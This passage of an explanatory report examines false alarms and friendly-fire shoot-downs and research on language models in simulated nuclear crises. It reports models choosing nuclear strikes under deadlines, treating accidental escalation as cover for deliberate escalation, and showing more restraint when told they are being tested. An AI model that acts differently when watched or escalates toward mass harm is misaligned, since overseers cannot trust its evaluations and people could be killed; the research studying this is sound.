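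It is also doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the same interviewer that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before launching anything. The satellite warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled calls that seem to have come from there asking him for more information. His role was to advise, and he could not veto a launch. Chatham House describes a more modest danger, in which a confirmed alarm could have led to a preliminary command that would have readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order. Petrov's case is good evidence that an officer can resist a machine's repeated warnings under great pressure, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if he had accepted them.

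### The Patriot shoot-downs

Twenty years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, believed false alarms and fired. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen.

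The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the software's mistake. The software recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The software also checked whether the object replied to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the plane, but the missile battery had not loaded it.

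The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the sky. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been a poor choice if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

On 2 April a battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq for a ballistic missile. According to an account of the official findings in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm from automated systems, the battery reported the supposed missile to its command centre, where staff also labelled the jet's path a missile track. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. The command centre staff had much the same information as the battery, as was also the case with the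 two generals in Cuba.

The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem but that operator training never took it into account. Crews practised set drills in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Kahn and colleagues add that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the attack and did. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American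 investigation of the Tornado shoot-down found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

How reliable Patriot looks depends on what one counts. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compares the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged with about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software correctly classified all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would still raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of its missile alarms. The system would be 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, but a crew could still have good reason to doubt an alarm.

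The kind of alarm also mattered. American crews fired on ten objects labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only object they fired on that was labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that crews should have trusted some kinds of alarm more than others.

### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. This time the sensors were right. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and combat control to track many targets at once. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and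 sending only a Mode III transponder code, the kind that airliners use. But the crew in the ship's combat information centre thought an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The first mistake involved a stray signal. The sailor responsible for identification had pointed his IFF equipment at Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and it kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, probably from a plane on the ground. He attributed the code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor then checked the airline timetable and said that no flight was due. The room was dark, the ship and the airport were in different time zones, and Flight 655 had left late.

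After that, new information seemed to confirm that the aircraft was an F-14. The man relaying data about it began reporting that it was losing height, and by the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser trusted the people making the reports and passed them on without checking the console in front of him. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

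A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment off the desks.

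The crew's experience in the Gulf may also have misled them. In the month before, American ships had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military planes and only two were to airliners. But ships challenged aircraft that looked suspicious, and well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week. Sailors who remembered the challenges would have underestimated how common airliners were.

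Petrov's expectations had helped him because he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the alarm did not match it. The Vincennes crew's idea of an attack was so loose that almost anything fitted it. They even counted the pilot's failure to answer their warnings against him, although he was probably busy with his climb and not listening to the emergency frequency. In some of the warnings, they called him an "Iranian fighter" or an F-14.

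Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had planned to attack at 20 nautical miles, but held off when the ship detected no signals from a fighter's radar. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors recalled identifying it as an airliner, but the officer they said they told did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless for other reasons, including its course and what he knew of the F-14's ability to attack ships, and these would have applied even if it had been a fighter. The men on the Sides gave their accounts after they knew what had happened, and they had not been distracted by a gun battle. Still, their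 accounts show that people could read the evidence correctly at the time.

The investigation does not support later accounts, including the one by Kahn and colleagues, that say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. A crew member labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The Mode III signal did not prove that the plane was an airliner either, because military planes could also send it. So the crew misread correct measurements that should have made them doubt their own identification, rather than overruling a correct one from Aegis.

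Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the final report of a dive might have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, since an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on the ship. That was a fair point, but Fogarty also wrote in his report that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, so knowing that the plane was climbing would at least have given the captain a reason to hesitate.

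### Tehran in 2020 and the Red Sea in 2024

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were waiting for an American response. A Revolutionary Guards unit shot down the airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it without realigning it properly with north. The launcher's bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and a plane climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from somewhere else. The operator tried to tell his superiors, but the message never reached them, and he fired without the permission he needed. General Grechko had also acted without permission in Cuba when he could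 not reach his commander.

The head of the Guards' aerospace force said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the operator fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open and for offering little proof of its account. If the Iranian account is right, the radar detected a real aircraft but gave the wrong bearing because of human error, and another person trusted that bearing.

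The American cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, when it fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the cruiser's crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Such a missile, flying low over the sea, may appear on a ship's radar only a minute or two before impact. The crew also had reason to expect retaliation, because the group had reached the Red Sea about a week earlier and had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships there.

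The ship's equipment was giving the crew an unreliable picture. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out, and that IFF information was sometimes out of date or missing. The Navy's investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information (Breaking Defense, 2025). They also criticised others in the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and for failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns. Janes quotes the Navy on a "lack of forceful backup", which roughly means that subordinates did not press their doubts, much as nobody on the Vincennes pressed the correct doubt that someone had voiced.

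Kahn and colleagues wrote that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the machine, while the Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. A month later, the crew of the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, nevertheless trusted the technology too much. A service's general attitude to automation evidently does not determine how a particular crew will behave under threat.

### Why these cases do not give a success rate

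These incidents are not a representative sample. They are known because something went badly wrong or because somebody eventually told the story. It isn't safe to conclude from them that people rarely correct machines, or that, like Petrov, they do so when it matters most.

The record of conventional air defence overrepresents failures, because when a crew doubts an alarm and holds fire, the friendly aircraft lands and there may be no inquiry. For example, two shoot-downs could result from 20 false alarms in which crews correctly held fire 18 times, or from only two false alarms in which they fired both times. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions" in 2003, but it did not report how often the software mistook one for a missile and the crew refused to fire.

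For nuclear warning, the bias runs the other way, because a false alarm that led to full nuclear war might leave few people to study it. False alarms that officers dismissed can become well known, and Petrov's became the subject of a film. But these can also stay secret for years. Petrov's former commander, Yury Votintsev, revealed the incident only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Petrov said that otherwise he "would have forgotten about it like a bad dream". A history of Soviet and Russian nuclear incidents (Podvig, 2025) identifies Petrov's false alarm and Russian radar's detection of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995 as the two most prominent early-warning events. Officers must have assessed far more signals over several decades, and most of their decisions, right or wrong, are unknown to the public.

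Surviving records can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially told the public, incorrectly, that Flight 655 had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. Without the ship's tapes, historians might now write that the Vincennes' radar and crew had agreed.

Dismissing an alarm is not always wise. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer they told was expecting American bombers and, like Petrov, thought the signal had an innocent explanation. He told them not to worry about it, but the planes were Japanese and on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor.

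To measure how often people correct a machine, researchers need a record of every alarm, including those on which nobody fired, and need to know which alarms were true. Armed forces rarely publish this information. Researchers can produce it in an experiment, because they decide in advance when the machine's advice will be wrong.

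## Would an AI have shown more restraint in a crisis?

No one can test what an AI would have done in Kennedy's place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so claims about it rest partly on guesses about how people would have built it. Researchers can, though, put large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, into simulated crises. In some of these simulations the models readily used nuclear weapons, but changing the rules, the wording of the prompt or even the language it was written in made the same model much more or less aggressive.

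### A machine trained on doctrine

The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings, argues that an AI trained on the ideas and procedures of the Cold War might have started a nuclear war on three occasions. In 1962 American officials considered the Western Hemisphere closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out Soviet warheads in Cuba. A system "cautious" by the standards of the day would have recommended destroying the missiles before they were ready. In Petrov's case, doctrine called for immediate retaliation against an incoming attack.

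The third occasion was Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO forces practised for nuclear war by putting dummy warheads on aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were dummies, and Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons with real warheads. When American intelligence noticed, US Air Force general Leonard Perroots realised what had happened and advised against responding in kind. O'Hanlon thinks an AI following standard procedure would have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

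O'Hanlon assumes that the machine would have learned little besides doctrine. But the Joint Chiefs, who wanted an air strike, and Kennedy, who decided against one, had absorbed the same doctrine. O'Hanlon compares a typical machine with the particular people who turned out to be right. He concedes that people will not always show restraint and that a very good AI might have shown it, perhaps more reliably than some people.

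Marion Messmer of Chatham House points out that data on nuclear crises are scarce, and that a system trained on other crises could misread the signals in a nuclear one (Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Designers in 1962 would have had to invent training scenarios, which would have built their assumptions about the enemy into the machine. Using today's language models as stand-ins for that machine raises a different problem, because their training text includes histories of how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

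The machine's objective matters as much as its training. Suppose a warning system estimates the probability of a real attack at *p*. Let *A* be the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real, and *B* the harm from retaliating if it is not. A system that minimises expected harm should retaliate only if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Petrov later put the odds at even, and at those odds the system should retaliate only if *A* is greater than *B*. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet nuclear forces, so *A* would have been relatively small unless the missiles killed the leaders who could order a response, while *B* would have been the harm of starting a nuclear war. With those values the machine would have waited, as Petrov did. But designers who believed in immediate retaliation would in effect have set *A* very high, and the same machine would have fired.

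An AI with a good objective could still lack facts it needed, just as the Joint Chiefs did not know that there were warheads in Cuba. Petrov knew that his warning system was new and relatively untested, but a machine would have taken this into account only if somebody had given it that information.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. One had a young, image-conscious president and 1,944 warheads, while the other had an unpredictable premier, 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and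 329 turns in total.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent risk of accidentally escalating by one to three further steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

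At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, in limited strikes mostly against military targets, in all but one of the games (95 per cent). In the exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, which targets major cities, occurred in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions, which accidents escalated to all-out war.

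No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 ended after a set number of turns, between 12 and 20, with victory going to the side that held more territory. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it won 75 per cent of the games with deadlines but none of the open-ended ones, in which opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. Claude escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game, but its win rate fell from 100 per cent in open-ended games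 to 33 per cent in those with deadlines.

In one scenario, the side that held more ground on turn 15 would win the rights to a mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came, and it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Because of the deadline, holding back on the last turn meant certain defeat. But the model did not face the kind of time pressure that General Grechko faced in Cuba, since nothing in the rules gave it less time to compute on the last turn than on the first.

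Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios' stories. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the nation's survival was under threat, and in one, success required "decisive nuclear action". The scenario about a contest over minerals had neither feature, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. He suggests that this training set a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome, but says he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint under a deadline. In one game it ordered several nuclear strikes while "explicitly avoiding population centers", but an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

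### What the rules rewarded

The design of the game accounts for some of this aggression. A player gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and territory decided the winner. The rules counted damage to armed forces but not civilian deaths. Every scenario also included a warning that backing down or losing would be disastrous. A model that played to win therefore had good reason to avoid concessions.

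Payne's list of options also included no exchange of concessions like the one that settled the 1962 crisis, though it did include a ceasefire proposal and several kinds of withdrawal. His results therefore do not show that the models would have refused the terms Khrushchev accepted.

The accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games, are closer to what happened in Cuba. Like the U-2 shootdown, they left one side unable to tell whether the other's leader had intended the attack. The shootdown alarmed Khrushchev, but Claude and GPT-5.2 sometimes reasoned that an accident of their own was useful because it made them look more willing to take risks or gave cover for a deliberate escalation.

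Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the running score and asked for one recommendation at a time. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. They varied the country and sometimes added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. They put every question to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

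The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations of actual use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. The models tested included GPT-5.2, which had used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games.

Behaviour in the two studies differed less than their figures do, because Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. A large gap between the studies would still remain, probably partly because of Payne's scoring and the way his crises built up over many turns.

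In the benchmark's more worrying result, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

On average, the models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since the models' reasoning drew on each country's stated policies. The added sentences about national survival and a strategic strike had a smaller effect. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Without answers from human experts to the same questions, nobody can say whether a panel of officials would choose nuclear options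 more or less often than the models did.

### The same choice in Japanese

In another test, described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models had to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate. The decision came in the last round of a board game about a fictional resource. The first nine rounds were the same for every model. The models were told that their country's leaders expected to win, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. Launching guaranteed victory, although in one version the attacker was already far ahead and did not need to launch. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

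When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Language made little difference when it was losing badly, with launches in 97 per cent of runs in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

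To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, in the version of the scenario where it was already winning, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction it launched in 40 per cent, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

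Claude's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or the loss of millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that the model had learned ways of writing about nuclear weapons that came from Japan's experience of them. Hiroshima came up only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Moral language also accompanied restraint in English, where the model launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 in which it did not. This does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

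The experiment has two limitations. A Claude model translated the prompts, so the translation may have caused part of the effect, though it cannot explain the results obtained with the same English prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and the board-game setting removed that form of restraint.

Models may also show more restraint when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that described the exercise as a test of their alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's willingness fell. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. A military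 that tested a model openly could therefore be misled about the advice the model would give in use.

Chupilkin's models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, successors to the three in Payne's tournament. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models and the ones of theirs that Jensen and Touchent tested, so the published rates describe older systems. Sensitivity to wording has persisted across several generations, so it is more likely to hold for current models than any particular launch rate.

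### When experts play the same game

An older experiment includes the human comparison that these tests lack. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three long-superseded OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The game was set during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the second round, a new American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

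GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Of the expert teams that had tried to de-escalate in the first round, about 65 per cent made aggressive choices in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models.

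GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the researchers added the president's instructions to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The models were poor at imitating a group of people with different views. The advisers in their simulated discussions made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. Payne's newer models reasoned at much greater length but kept their characteristic styles whichever leader they played. Telling a model that it is a cautious president evidently does not make it decide like one. Kennedy had encouraged his advisers to argue, so simulated advisers who rarely disagreed would have been little use to him.

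### Playing without fear

A language model has no body and cannot fear death. Payne suggests that this may be why his models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool, whereas fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. Another explanation he offers is that human restraint may be more fragile than it looks, given that people have had only 80 years to show whether they would use nuclear weapons in a great-power crisis.

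The first explanation is plausible, but fear also led the Soviet generals in Cuba to shoot, so removing it would not have pushed every decision the same way. A model can also reproduce the reasoning of frightened or proud people because it has learned from their writing. Claude justified one major nuclear escalation by arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. Some American generals felt much the same about Kennedy's restraint. Payne's models also made a common human mistake by predicting that GPT-5.2 would stay passive because it had been passive so far.

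Human players are also an imperfect standard. The experts in the Taiwan game were in no danger, and nobody would have died if they had chosen badly. Early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, according to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues, but the people in that comparison were also only playing. Such games are best for testing the effect of changing one thing, such as a deadline or a sentence in the prompt. They cannot show whether a model would have been more restrained than a submarine captain who thought he was about to die.

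### Advice instead of a launch order

One reply is that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. It adds that armed forces need help finding moving targets in conventional wars but have little use for AI in nuclear targeting, where targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes handing such decisions to language models.

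This is a strong objection to reading the simulations as forecasts of a machine starting a war, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a leader who would never hand over the decision may still rely on software for assessments and options. AI Frontiers also argues that leaders would probably not blindly follow an AI against their own judgement. But in a crisis they may have formed a bad judgement, or none yet. Kennedy leaned towards bombing on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and an AI that produced a detailed strike plan within minutes might have strengthened that view before anyone had worked out an alternative.

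The commentary's own account of the danger supports this concern. It notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals in 1962 came in the first few days. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. AI-guided hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to less than ten minutes. Quick, confident advice could also rush leaders, even when they have time to wait.

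Messmer points out that AI might also give leaders more time to think and to calm a crisis, by analyzing warning data faster. But the same system might instead produce a false attack warning that nobody can check before the deadline. Much depends on whether commanders use the minutes saved to question the warning or to act on it sooner.

O'Hanlon argues that a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear-capable weapons. Such attacks could lead to a nuclear launch. The air strike that Kennedy's advisers recommended in 1962 would have used conventional bombs, so a ban limited to nuclear launches would have allowed an AI to order it.

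## Do soldiers follow AI target recommendations or reject them?

Experiments can show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, which records of real incidents cannot. The results so far conflict. In a 2024 American experiment, people reversed most of their decisions about whether to kill when a robot randomly disagreed with them. More recent studies have mostly found that cadets and military personnel keep to their own judgement or trust a human analyst more than a machine. Much of the difference seems to come from how sure people are of what they have seen and whether they see the machine fail.

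### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play the part of a drone operator. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

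The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire in 61.9 per cent. Their identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time before they heard the robot, but 53.8 per cent of the time after it disagreed, little better than chance. They kept some sense of when they had been mistaken. If they had changed their answers just as often regardless of whether the first one was right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

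People who changed their answer to match the robot's were initially less confident, averaging 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept their answer. Their confidence did not rise after they switched, so they seem to have adopted the robot's view without being convinced by it. People who thought the robot was intelligent switched more often. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and in a second experiment people trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

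Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop a strike than to start one. This is mildly reassuring about software that proposes targets.

Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people unsure, not to resemble real military target identification. Participants could not check anything once the symbol had gone, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. A soldier watching a live video feed usually has more information. The participants were in a position closer to that of the analyst in the Airwars story, who had to rely on an unchecked machine translation.

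### What the West Point percentages count

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. Both groups judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

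In most rounds, participants then received advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing that process. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers measured the two biases using only the AI advice from the five easier rounds, because in the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice by looking.

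The study reports how often people followed wrong advice in two ways, and the figures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept the first answer when the AI was right, as a share of all the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

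The figure of 3.9 per cent comes from 20 mistakes in 516 rounds. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have made this mistake in them. The modelled rates exclude the rounds where the AI was right and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They are more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when the software is wrong. At these rates, a cadet would follow a wrong recommendation about one time in twelve, and a young civilian nearly one time in five. On either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

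The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. The researchers counted cadets as averse if they kept their first answer when the AI was right. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, but their total of 516 rounds is close to the number of *all* the easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524). If the total does include them all, a cadet who correctly said "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI agreed was recorded as rejecting good advice.

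The size of the result supports that reading. The AI was right in roughly 260 of the cadets' rounds, and the study records aversion in 229 of them. The cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice, so they would already have agreed with the AI in most of those rounds. The 44 per cent therefore probably consists largely of people whose answer already matched the AI's, and it is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

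The two groups differed in more than military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. A more serious difference is that the public scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 50. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at recognising aircraft.

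Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, and whether it was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Such trust is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. In service, the assurance would come from whoever tested and approved the system, and even a careful officer would have little way of checking it.

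### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the survey to test whether knowing more about AI makes people rely on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they think they understand it but have not yet learned its limits. People who know a lot would come closest to the right amount of trust. Psychologists call the overconfidence of people with a little knowledge the Dunning-Kruger effect.

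The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. People also relied more on sources described as better tested.

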